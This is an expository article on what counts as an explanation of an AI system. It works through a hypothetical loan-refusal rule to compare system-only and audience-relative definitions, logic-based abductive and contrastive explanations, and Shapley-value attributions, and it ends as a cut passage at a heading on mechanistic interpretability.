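# What counts as an explanation of an AI system: definitions by the system alone and definitions that include the recipient

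## What does it mean to call an explanation a transfer of knowledge?

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output, or of how it produces its outputs in general. Researchers have tried to generate such accounts since the expert systems of the 1970s, which were programs that reasoned from explicit rules. Interest grew again in the late 2010s, as organisations began to base loans, diagnoses and other decisions on models that learn from data and are too complex for a person to read. This research field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

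Authors in this field often describe an explanation as a transfer of knowledge, in which someone who knows something about the system passes it on to someone who does not. They disagree about what determines the explanation's content. Under a system-only definition, the content depends only on the model, its inputs and its outputs. Under a recipient-relative definition, it also depends on what the recipient knows, asks or needs.

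### A refused loan

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model uses three facts about each loan applicant. H is 1 if the applicant's debt is high, L is 1 if income is low, and N is 1 if there is no guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't). The model refuses the loan if H = 1, or if L and N are both 1. In logical notation, refusal = H ∨ (L ∧ N). Three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of applicant.

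| High debt (H) | Low income (L) | No guarantor (N) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| **0** | **1** | **1** | **refuse** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse |

One applicant has low debt, a low income and no guarantor (the row in bold), and the model refuses her.

Her refusal is the explanandum, the fact to be explained. The explainer, a person or a system, gives the explanation to the recipient, whom some authors call the explainee or the audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats these three as the minimum for any explanation. The explainer need not be the system being explained. In that paper's example, a smart home app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine, and in other situations the two swap roles. Philosophers of science add the explanans, the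 explanatory content. In her case, it might be "your income is low and you have no guarantor".

An explanation can also cover more than one refusal. A local explanation accounts for a single output, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. In the loan case, a local explanation covers the bold row and a global one covers all eight rows. A correct local explanation may leave most of the model unexplained, since the applicant can learn exactly why the model refused her without learning that it refuses every applicant with high debt.

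### Miller's three senses and Lewis's causal histories

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) distinguished three things called explanation. The first is a cognitive process, in which a person works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. In the case of the refused applicant, this means noticing that the model would have approved her with either a higher income or a guarantor, and that her debt played no part. The second is the product of that process, here the sentence about income and guarantor. The third is a social process, the transfer of knowledge from explainer to recipient, which normally aims to give the recipient enough information to understand the causes.

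Miller did not think the product was enough by itself. He used the term "causal attribution" for extracting a causal chain and displaying it. A person might build an explanation from the chain, but nobody has yet given her one, and Miller doubted that lay users could interpret such a chain for most AI models. He also acknowledged that people explain things for reasons other than transfer, such as to persuade or to assign blame. A designer who mainly wants users to trust a system might even prefer a less likely but more convincing explanation to the true cause, and it would be odd to call what those users receive knowledge.

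Miller opened his discussion of definitions with a passage from the philosopher David Lewis, who held in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation* that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causal history contains everything on which the event depended, directly or through a series of steps. In Lewis's example, a car crash results from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, each of which has its own causes. One person may call the tyre the cause, while another blames the drink. On Lewis's view, they disagree only about which part of the causal history is most salient for the inquiry.

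Lewis also noticed that "explanation" can mean either an act of explaining or a body of information, which may exist without anyone ever having conveyed it. He called the largest true body of information about an event's causal history the whole explanation. It does not depend on any recipient. Lewis thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much, let alone convey it, but he used it as a fixed standard for judging how partial shorter answers are.

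The part of the causal history that runs through the loan model is short enough to print, since it consists of the rule and three inputs. But Lewis's definition also includes the causes of the inputs and the rule. The applicant's income may be low because she lost her job, and the rule came from past repayment data or from a manager's decision. A definition that refers to "the system alone" therefore has to specify where the system begins, because the causal facts do not determine that.

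Lewis extended his account from single events to kinds of events. Explaining why struck matches light in general means giving information about what their causal histories have in common, such as friction, small hot spots and the release of oxygen. Global explanations of models resemble this, but the five refusals in the loan example's table have no single cause in common. Four involve high debt, while the applicant's own depends on income and the missing guarantor. Lewis also allowed generalisations about most cases. "The model mostly refuses people with high debt" would be one, if such people make up most of the refusals, but it would mislead this applicant.

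### The message and the change in the recipient

The word "transfer" can refer to what the explainer sends or to what happens in the person who receives it. Suppose someone at the bank says only that the applicant's debt was not high. A loan officer who knows the rule and knows that the model refused the applicant can deduce that her income is low and she has no guarantor, because only one of the five refused combinations has H = 0. The applicant, who does not know the rule, learns at most that debt was not the reason. A second officer, who already has her file open, learns nothing. All three heard the same true statement but learned different amounts from it, and no inspection of the model could reveal how much each person learned.

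Lewis described a similar case from optics. A beam of light travels through a block of glass from A to B and passes through C on the way. Asked why it passes through C, someone might answer that C lies on the path that takes the least time. Lewis granted that someone might learn about the causes of the beam's course from this answer, but only if they already knew enough about how light travels to supply the missing premises.

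Lewis listed seven ways in which an act of explaining can fall short, but he did not conclude that explanation is relative to a recipient. The information may be false. It may be true but too weak, or leave open possibilities that are too unlike one another. The explainer may have been guessing. The other four failures involve the recipient: she may already know the information, it may not be the sort she most wants, she may be unable to absorb or believe it, or she may start with a mistaken explanation that the explainer fails to correct. Lewis declined to say whether an explanation with one of these defects is a bad explanation or no explanation at all. He said the same list would apply to telling someone about Melbourne's tram network, and that explanation therefore has no special pragmatics.

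Much of the disagreement about AI explanations depends on the question that Lewis set aside, which is whether a failure on the recipient's side only makes an explanation worse or means that none has taken place. If it only makes the explanation worse, the definition can cover the system alone, with a separate account of good communication. Otherwise, the recipient belongs in the definition. Pragmatists in the philosophy of science lean towards including the recipient. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarises their position as holding that no explanation is ideal across all contexts, and that it was a mistake from the outset to think of explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, as description is.

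Technical work often handles the ambiguity by using different names for the message and its reception. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, defines an explanation mathematically as a function that maps an explanandum to an explanans. If the explanandum is an image classifier's label for a photograph, the function might be an algorithm that highlights influential regions, and the explanans is the resulting heatmap. What a person infers from the heatmap is a separate step that depends on her mental model, her internal picture of how the system works. *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* makes much the same distinction, calling explanation objective and interpretation subjective. *GFGE* (2026) instead treats explanation itself as relational and communicative. It describes an analyst who reads the evidence through one framework and gives an account to a recipient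 who reads that account through another, so the recipient may not receive the meaning the analyst intended. The three works largely agree about what happens between model and person, but they differ over which part of that process to call explanation.

### Definitions that name an audience

Several well-known definitions explicitly include the recipient. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) started from a dictionary entry that defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They pointed out that this depends on the audience in two ways, because details and reasons that suit one audience may not suit another, and only the audience can find the result clear. Their own definition therefore begins "Given a certain audience" and equates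 explainability with the details and reasons the model supplies to help that audience easily understand how it works.

The audience matters less in the survey's discussion of measurement. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues thought it hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood something, but possible to measure objectively how far a model's internals can be explained, for instance by counting the parameters that a simplification removes. That count is the same for every audience. They acknowledged that visualisations and explanations in ordinary language are not suited to such counts, and left general measures as an open problem.

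Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, show the same pattern in a formula. They defined the explainability of a prediction as the extent of "transferable qualitative understanding" of how input relates to prediction, in a form friendly to the recipient. Their measure is

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I),

where Nᵢ is the number of separate pieces of information in the input, Nₒ the number in the explanation, and I the degree to which these pieces interact, between 0 and 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. For the loan model Nᵢ is 3, and an explanation that mentions income and guarantor has an Nₒ of 2, so with equal weights E comes to 5/18 plus a third of (1 − I). The formula has no term for who is reading. The rationale behind it does concern people, who can usually hold only about seven pieces of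 information in mind at once, but it concerns people in general, and Islam and colleagues left studies with human participants outside the scope of their work.

Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (2020) give a more demanding definition in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context*. They say an explanation represents fair and accurate assessments that an explainer makes to transfer relevant knowledge about a scenario to a recipient. The scenario is the input, the model and the output taken together. The definition covers both the message and its effect, because "accurate" ties the explanation to the model and they treat the transfer of relevant knowledge as a function of the information the recipient gains. The transfer can be passive or active. A passive explanation is a statement based on the scenario alone, while an active one answers a question and also depends on the recipient's knowledge. Their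 definition therefore includes both system-only and recipient-relative explanations. They called it ambitious and challenging to apply, and named modelling a recipient's knowledge as one of the difficult open questions.

A definition of explanation can include a recipient without requiring communication. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, described explanations as enabling a human to complete her mental model of a system, and noted that the producer and the recipient could be the same person. Lewis similarly allowed that Sherlock Holmes has explained the clues once he has solved the crime, even if he tells nobody. Neither case requires one person to tell another anything, but somebody's knowledge still has to change.

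Sokol and Flach (2021) objected to the word "knowledge". In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, they maintained that explainability produces understanding, which a recipient reaches by reasoning about what she can see of a model in the light of what she already knows. They distinguished between a functional understanding of a light switch, which is knowing that flipping it turns on the bulb, and a structural one, which covers the circuit and carries over to other devices. The objection has some force in the loan case, where the applicant could memorise the rule and still fail to see that a guarantor would have reversed the decision. Lewis's work offers a possible reply, since he argued that if understanding an event just means having explanatory information about it, then requiring explanations to produce understanding adds nothing. The requirement would add something under Delseny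 and colleagues' definition of understanding as the ability to draw inferences about a system's behaviour without running experiments on it. By that standard, the applicant who can only recite the rule has received the information but does not understand the system.

More recent definitions still differ on whether to include the recipient. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose, whereas the function in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) takes only the explanandum as its input.

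Some writers call a system-only definition of explanation "intrinsic". In machine learning, the word also describes models simple enough to read directly. Islam and colleagues, for instance, call linear regression, which predicts by adding up weighted inputs, intrinsically interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call such models transparent and contrast them with models that need post-hoc explanation, meaning techniques that people apply afterwards to a model they cannot read. The loan rule is intrinsically interpretable in this sense, whether or not an explanation of one of its refusals depends on who is asking.

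### Knowledge about the system and knowledge about the world

A model's output is usually a claim about something other than the model. The loan model in effect classifies the applicant as a poor risk, which is a claim about her and her future payments. An explanation of the model describes how it produced that output. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes this distinction by treating a model as a fixed function from measurements to predictions and reserving the terms interpretability and explainability for "meta questions" about that function.

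Ordinary conversation mixes facts about the world with facts about the program. Miller's paper includes an imagined dialogue with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The user asks why it labelled an image as a spider and not a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do. This is a fact about animals that the program also uses in its reasoning. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This is a fact about the program, and it would be true even if the labels were wrong.

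Adapting an explanation to its recipient can blur the line between explanation and justification. Verma and colleagues gave an example in which a bank rejects a loan request because the applicant's existing loans make the risk too high. In their version for an expert, the reason is the high risk implied by several earlier loans. In their longer version for a novice, the bank is unlikely to get its money back because the applicant has already borrowed a lot. They meant both versions to convey the same logic in different words. But the novice's version contains a prediction about repayment, which could be false even if the model did exactly what the expert's version describes. The novice's version is close to what Miller, following earlier authors, called a justification, a defense of a decision as good that need not describe how the system reached it. Someone who wanted to know whether the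 bank had treated her correctly could confuse the two.

### The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

Delseny and colleagues observed that different groups expect different kinds of explanation. Regular users want one that is easy to interpret and has few details, developers want precise information about how inputs relate to outputs, and outside bodies such as regulators need to check that a model has the required properties. Verma and colleagues put another group first, the people who receive a system's predictions or recommendations. Three people might ask why the loan model refused the applicant.

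The applicant probably wants to know what she could do about the rejection. A good answer for her is that the model would have approved her if she had found a guarantor. Her low income also contributed, but she may not be able to raise it by next month. If she is convinced that her debts were to blame, she needs to hear first that they were not, or she may spend a year paying them off in order to get approved.

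The loan officer can see on the form that the client's income is low and that she has listed no guarantor. Repeating these facts to him would be what Lewis called stale news. He doesn't know the rule that connects them, and in particular whether either fact alone would have led to a refusal. He needs to know this to advise the next client as well.

An auditor may be interested in this applicant only as a test case. She wants the entire table to compare it with the bank's lending policy. She might notice that a guarantor makes no difference to an applicant with high debt, however good their income. Neither of the others had reason to ask about this.

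## Can an explanation be defined by the system alone?

The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor each want something different from an explanation of the refusal, which may be a reason to say that it has three explanations. The main argument for leaving them out of the definition is that recipients can be wrong. If the applicant wrongly blames her debts, an explainer who wants to convince her has a reason to blame them too. Her mistake can't affect the explanation if the model alone determines it.

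### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) described this problem for explanations that are small models, such as a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an output) that imitates a large neural network. She called an explanation's format its vehicle, which can include a size limit, such as trees less than ten questions deep. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its vehicle allows. A persuasive explanation matches it less closely than its vehicle allows, often to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Herman didn't treat all persuasion as wrong, since people need explanations they can follow, and she counted simplification as one of the most common forms of persuasion.

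Herman's warning was about evaluation. Researchers often test explanations on people, and people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If a user's idea of the system is wrong, then beyond some point the user will rate an explanation higher for matching that idea, even as the explanation becomes less faithful to the model. The applicant might rate an explanation that blames her debt higher than the true one. Herman expected publication to make this worse, because researchers copy the methods that score best and may not know that a method scored well by suiting a bias most users share. She argued this in a position paper and ran no experiment to find out how often it happens.

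She proposed two remedies. One is to put the user's beliefs into the formula that the explanation has to minimise, by adding the term

C Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))².

Here y_user is the output that the user expects for an input, ŷ_expl is the output that the explanation predicts, and C is the user's conviction, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far she trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a designer adds this term to the squared error between explanation and model, and the model approves an applicant (0) whom a fully convinced user (C = 1) expects it to refuse (1). The explanation that minimises the total predicts ½, halfway between the model's actual output and the user's mistaken expectation. The formula at least shows how much accuracy the designer gave up, but it requires a record of what the user believes, which Herman acknowledged would be expensive to collect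 and incomplete.

In her other remedy, the researcher first builds the most faithful explanation possible in the format, without trying to simplify it, and only then adapts it to people. In Herman's example, a standard algorithm produces a decision tree of depth 40, and the researcher then removes everything below depth 10. Researchers can check the first tree against the model without human participants, and separately measure how much less faithful the smaller tree is.

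Shortening an explanation can make it wrong for the person who asked for it. A decision tree for the loan model tests debt, then income, then the guarantor. Cut to one test, it becomes "refuse if debt is high, otherwise approve". This rule matches the model for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, more than any other one-test rule. The applicant who asked for the explanation is of the eighth kind, which the model refuses and the rule approves.

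The same rule also exposes a gap in Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. As a shortened version of the full tree, the rule is persuasive. But if the vehicle is "trees with one question", the rule is descriptive, because no other tree of that kind matches the model better. The classification therefore depends on the choice of vehicle, which the model doesn't determine.

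### The definition of an intrinsic explanation

Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) stated the system-only position formally in *Greybox XAI*. Let f be a classifier that takes inputs from a space X and assigns labels from a set Y. They call an explanation of f intrinsic if it depends only on elements, parameters and operations present in f, X or Y. Their reason, which is close to Herman's, is that if an explanation depends on anything else, nobody can be sure that the extra material hasn't distorted the real grounds for the decision.

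Their example of a failure is LIME, a widely used method. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple second model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation describes this second model, so it isn't intrinsic. Linear regression passes because multiplying its own parameters by the input values describes exactly what it does.

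Bennetot and colleagues also required a good explanation to be objective, which means using symbols that most members of an audience understand in the same way, and valid, which means resembling what an expert in the field would say. Validity can conflict with being intrinsic. In one of their illustrations, a classifier labels a photograph of a rabbit, and "because it has a carrot" counts as an invalid explanation because no expert would give it. If the classifier did rely on the carrot, that would be the intrinsic explanation, and the one a developer most needs.

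The intrinsic condition is also too weak to define *the* explanation. It limits what information an explanation can use but doesn't specify how to combine it. The full table for the loan model meets this condition, and so does the statement that the model approves people with low debt, an adequate income and a guarantor. Researchers have proposed two main ways to derive a specific answer about one refusal from the model. One uses logic to find sets of inputs, and the other uses game theory to score each input.

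### Abductive and contrastive explanations

In the logic-based approach, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, write the guarantee as follows. For a model κ that gives the output c to the input v, a set of inputs α is sufficient if

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in α, then κ(x) = c.

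The set is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and contains no smaller sufficient set. Abductive explanations are also called "sufficient reasons" or "prime implicant explanations".

The applicant has H = 0, L = 1 and N = 1. Her low income alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model approves people with a low income, low debt and a guarantor. The missing guarantor alone doesn't guarantee one either. Together they do, because the model refuses everyone with L = N = 1, whether their debt is high or low. Her low debt is therefore unnecessary, and a minimal set excludes it. The only abductive explanation is {L, N}.

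A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs such that changing them, and no others, could change the output. The applicant has two such explanations, {L} and {N}, because changing either one alone would have changed the output.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, where a hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {L} and {N}. The only minimal set that shares a member with both is {L, N}, which is the abductive explanation. Likewise, the minimal sets that share a member with {L, N} are {L} and {N}. A guarantee of refusal must include a member of every contrastive explanation, because changing one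 that was left out entirely could lead to approval. Getting approved requires changing a member of every abductive explanation, because any left intact would still guarantee refusal. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

The theorem makes it possible to find the smallest abductive set by computing the contrastive sets first and deriving it from them. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this often takes less computation than searching for it directly. The theorem also gives a test of whether an input mattered. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that an input belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. Inputs that belong to neither are irrelevant to the decision, as debt is to the applicant's refusal.

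A feature is relevant in this sense to a single decision, not to the model as a whole. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues works through a function with the same logical form as the loan model. In loan terms, its example is a person with a low income, low debt and a guarantor, whom the model approves. The only abductive explanation of that approval is {H, N}, so her debt is now relevant and her income isn't.

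These definitions come close to what a defender of the system-only position wants. They don't mention anyone's knowledge, and any two people who apply them correctly to the applicant's refusal will get the same sets. But some refusals have more than one explanation. Someone with high debt, a low income and no guarantor has two abductive explanations, {H} and {L, N}, because high debt guarantees his refusal and so does the combination of low income and no guarantor. His contrastive explanations are {H, L} and {H, N}, because he would have to fix his debt and one of the other two problems.

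A common algorithm finds one abductive explanation by starting with all the input values and trying to drop them one at a time. If it tries debt first, it drops debt and ends with {L, N}. If it tries income first, it ends with {H}. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing the order is circular. The order affects the explanation's length and how long it takes to compute, but choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which the explanation was supposed to reveal. They also distinguish between a minimal explanation, which would stop being an explanation if any value were dropped, and a minimum one, which has the fewest values of any explanation. The minimum explanation for this man is {H}. If he hears only that, he may pay off his debts and still be refused.

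Contrastive explanations have a different weakness as advice. They show that an applicant altered in one particular way would get a different result, but they don't guarantee that result if something else changes too. In 2026 Ignatiev and colleagues introduced conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which list what has to change and what has to stay the same to guarantee the new output. One such explanation for the applicant is that the model will approve her if she finds a guarantor and her debt stays low, whatever happens to her income. Any reliable advice about how to get approved has to mention her debt, even though it is irrelevant to why the model refused her.

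### How long the logical answers are and what they cost

For small models, computers can find these sets quickly. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 inputs. For models made of many decision trees, finding an abductive explanation took a median of about a quarter of a second. These explanations had a median of eight inputs, whereas the sets of inputs to change usually had only one. For small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, the median abductive explanation had 15 inputs, about twice as many as Islam and colleagues thought people can hold in mind. Shortening such a list would make it readable, but the remaining inputs would no longer guarantee the output.

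Explanation length varies considerably with the data. In tests on random forests, another kind of tree-based model, *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports explanations that use an average of 5.6 of 12 inputs for a census dataset and 1.7 of 21 for a thyroid dataset.

Minimal sufficient sets of inputs are much harder to find for large neural networks. Checking whether a set is sufficient is NP-complete for these networks, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), so no known method is fast in every case. The number of checks needed to find a minimal set also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. According to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), the tool VeriX runs one check per input, so an image of 50 by 50 pixels needs 2,500 checks.

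*FAME* avoids part of this problem by replacing exact checks with cautious estimates of the network's possible outputs. Boumazouza and colleagues used it to produce what they describe as the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain more pixels than it needs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) sharply reduces the number of checks for networks that add up a separate contribution from each input, but says that the checks "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". For the largest models, therefore, nobody can currently compute the explanations that meet the logical definition.

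### Shapley values

Many users of explanations want to know how much each input mattered, which a set can't tell them. The most popular answer comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the inputs are the members and the output is what they share. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

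where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The function v gives a number to each set. An equivalent description is to reveal the inputs one by one in a random order, note how much v changes when input i appears, and average over all the orders.

The difficulty is in choosing v. The loan model can't run on income alone, so v({L}) needs a rule for handling debt and the guarantor. One rule averages the model's output over all the kinds of applicant who match the known inputs. Another fills in the unknown inputs from a reference applicant. The table gives v for both rules, counting a refusal as 1. The reference applicant has low debt, an adequate income and a guarantor, and is approved by the model.

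| Known inputs | v, averaging over all eight kinds | v, with the approved reference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 0 |
| H | 1/4 | 0 |
| L | 3/4 | 0 |
| N | 3/4 | 0 |
| H, L | 1/2 | 0 |
| H, N | 1/2 | 0 |
| L, N | 1 | 1 |
| H, L, N | 1 | 1 |

With three inputs, the weights in the formula are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. Under the averaging rule, the value of debt is

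1/3 × (1/4 − 5/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −5/24.

The same steps give income and the guarantor 7/24 each. The three values add up to 3/8, which is her output of 1 minus the average output of 5/8. With the approved applicant as the reference, debt gets 0, and income and the guarantor get 1/2 each.

Both calculations are correct. The first compares her with the average of the eight kinds, half of which have high debt, so her low debt counts in her favour. The second compares her with someone whose debt is also low, so debt can't account for any of the difference. The model approves two other kinds of applicant, and using each of them as the reference gives two more answers.

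| Compared with | Debt (H) | Income (L) | Guarantor (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average of all eight kinds | −5/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| low debt, adequate income, guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| low debt, adequate income, no guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| low debt, low income, guarantor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Advocates of Shapley values often cite a theorem showing that theirs is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) replied that the theorem applies only after v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features, has been chosen. They argued that researchers had defined v in so many ways that the uniqueness result had become meaningless.

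Sundararajan and Najmi also showed that some choices of v give credit to inputs that the model never uses. In their example, a model outputs y² and ignores a second input, x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Suppose v averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the known inputs. Then knowing that x is 5 identifies the rare case just as well as knowing that y is 5. The output of 25 in that case exceeds the average by about 22.5, and each input gets credit for half of this. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden characteristic could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses it. They found the same effect with data on 442 diabetes patients, where a linear model used only three of ten inputs but the other seven still received scores.

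Researchers disagree about which reference is best. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for the model's average output because a single reference input can be arbitrary. A common default sets every input value to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can also be arbitrary. In the loan data, all zeros happens to describe someone with no problems. If the bank had recorded "has a guarantor" instead of "has no guarantor", all zeros would describe someone without a guarantor, and the explanation would attribute the bank's refusal entirely to the applicant's income.

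Measuring faithfulness doesn't settle the matter, because different tests can favor different explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on data about financial and medical risks. One test removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The version that uses an all-zeros reference did best on it. Another test puts the inputs back and measures how quickly the model becomes confident again. A version that compares each case only with others that received particular outputs did best on that one.

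Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the value of v for every set of inputs. Three inputs have eight sets, and 30 have more than a billion. SHAP, the most widely used tool, therefore estimates the Shapley values. One version samples sets and fits a simple additive model to the results. By Bennetot and colleagues' test, an estimate obtained through a second model isn't intrinsic, even if the quantity it estimates is.

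### Should an irrelevant input score zero?

The applicant's debt is logically irrelevant to her refusal, but the averaging rule gives it a score of −5/24. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats results of this kind as a basic failure, because an input with no bearing on a prediction should have no importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives the stronger result that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are yes-or-no models and cases in which an irrelevant input has the largest score in absolute value.

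An input can also guarantee the output by itself and still have a Shapley value of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. The model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first is 0, it outputs 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 1/4.

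*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes these flaws entirely to the choice of v and proposes a replacement based on logic. The simplest function of this kind gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the applicant, the resulting scores are 0 for debt and 1/2 each for income and the guarantor, calculated without a reference applicant.

Whether the original scores are flawed depends on what someone wants to know. Low debt did make the applicant less likely to be refused than the average of the eight kinds, and −5/24 measures that correctly. The score misleads only a reader who thinks it measures what guaranteed the refusal. Létoffé and colleagues object to SHAP because it can mislead human decision-makers. That worry is reasonable, but it is about recipients, so choosing v to address it brings assumptions about readers into a definition that was supposed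 to do without them.

### The choices that the model leaves open

A critic of system-only definitions can generalise from this. The reference isn't part of the loan model, which produces the same eight outputs whichever reference someone chooses. Two other choices come from outside the model.

One is the choice of inputs. Suppose the bank replaced income and guarantor with a single input, "low income and no guarantor". The new model would make the same decision about every applicant as the old one. But the abductive explanation of the applicant's refusal would have one member instead of two, and she could no longer learn from the contrastive explanations that either a higher income or a guarantor would be enough. Averaged over the same eight kinds of applicant, the Shapley value of her debt would move from −5/24 to −3/16, even though the bank had not changed the debt input.

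Standard logical explanations also use only statements of the form "this input has this value". If the bank recorded income as an amount, the standard answer would be that her income was exactly 14,200. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* proposes widening each value to a range that preserves the guarantee, such as any income below 20,000. An explanation can also depend on how the output is expressed. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that expressing the same model's output as a probability, as log-odds (a rescaled probability) or as a yes-or-no decision can change both the signs of the scores and which input ranks as most important.

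The other choice is to prefer short answers. The full set {H, L, N} guarantees the applicant's refusal just as well as {L, N} does, and Ignatiev and colleagues justify dropping H by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler account. A defender can answer that minimality has little to do with brevity, since its purpose is to remove facts that don't contribute to the outcome. This is a good answer for the applicant, whose low debt did nothing to bring about the refusal, but not for the man who has all three problems. Neither of his explanations contains an unnecessary fact, so preferring {H} because it has fewer members is a preference for brevity.

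Some versions require further choices. The guarantee in *FAME* covers only altered inputs within a declared range. For example, if the range allows at most one fact about an applicant to change, the model refuses the man with three problems in every case, so the minimal explanation of his refusal is the empty set. When there are more than two outputs, a contrastive explanation must also specify the alternative. If the bank could also refer cases to a human, "why not approved?" and "why not referred?" might have different answers. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that contrastive explanations have a pragmatic component that abductive ones lack.

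The defender's best reply is to accept all of this and require the choices to be stated. An explanation would then be a function of the model, the input and a list of stated parameters. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but this doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Sundararajan and Najmi took this route with Baseline Shapley, which requires the user to supply a reference input and has its own proof of uniqueness. Létoffé and colleagues make the same point more generally, since the Shapley values are unique once someone has chosen the characteristic function v.

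This reply preserves most of what Herman wanted. Once the bank has declared its reference, the applicant's belief that her debts were to blame doesn't change the numbers, and an auditor can repeat the calculation and catch a mistake. The parameters also don't have to vary from person to person, since a regulator could set the same reference for every bank and customer.

But it also gives up the original claim that the model, its inputs and its outputs settle the explanation by themselves. Somebody has to choose the parameters, and that choice depends on what people want to find out. The applicant has good reason to compare herself with people the model approved, while an auditor studying the whole portfolio would prefer the average. A bank that wanted to play down the role of income could choose the reference in the last row of the table above, which puts all the weight on the missing guarantor.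 Declaring that choice would expose the bank only to readers who knew that other references would have given different results.

A defender might try to leave less open by taking more of the system into account. The logical definitions and Shapley values described here treat a model as a table of inputs and outputs. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that two models that always make the same predictions receive the same scores under the logic-based version of the Shapley value. This is desirable if the explanation should depend only on what a model does, but it means the scores can't distinguish two such models when one checks debt first and the other checks it last, or reflect any other part of how a network gets from input to output.

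## Does a neural network contain one correct explanation of itself?

A defender of the system-only position can also count a model's internal steps as part of the system. This is the approach of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of neural networks cause their behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this approach by arguing that a network that has learned a task well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, so researchers have something definite to find and can be wrong about it.

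### Two programs for the loan rule

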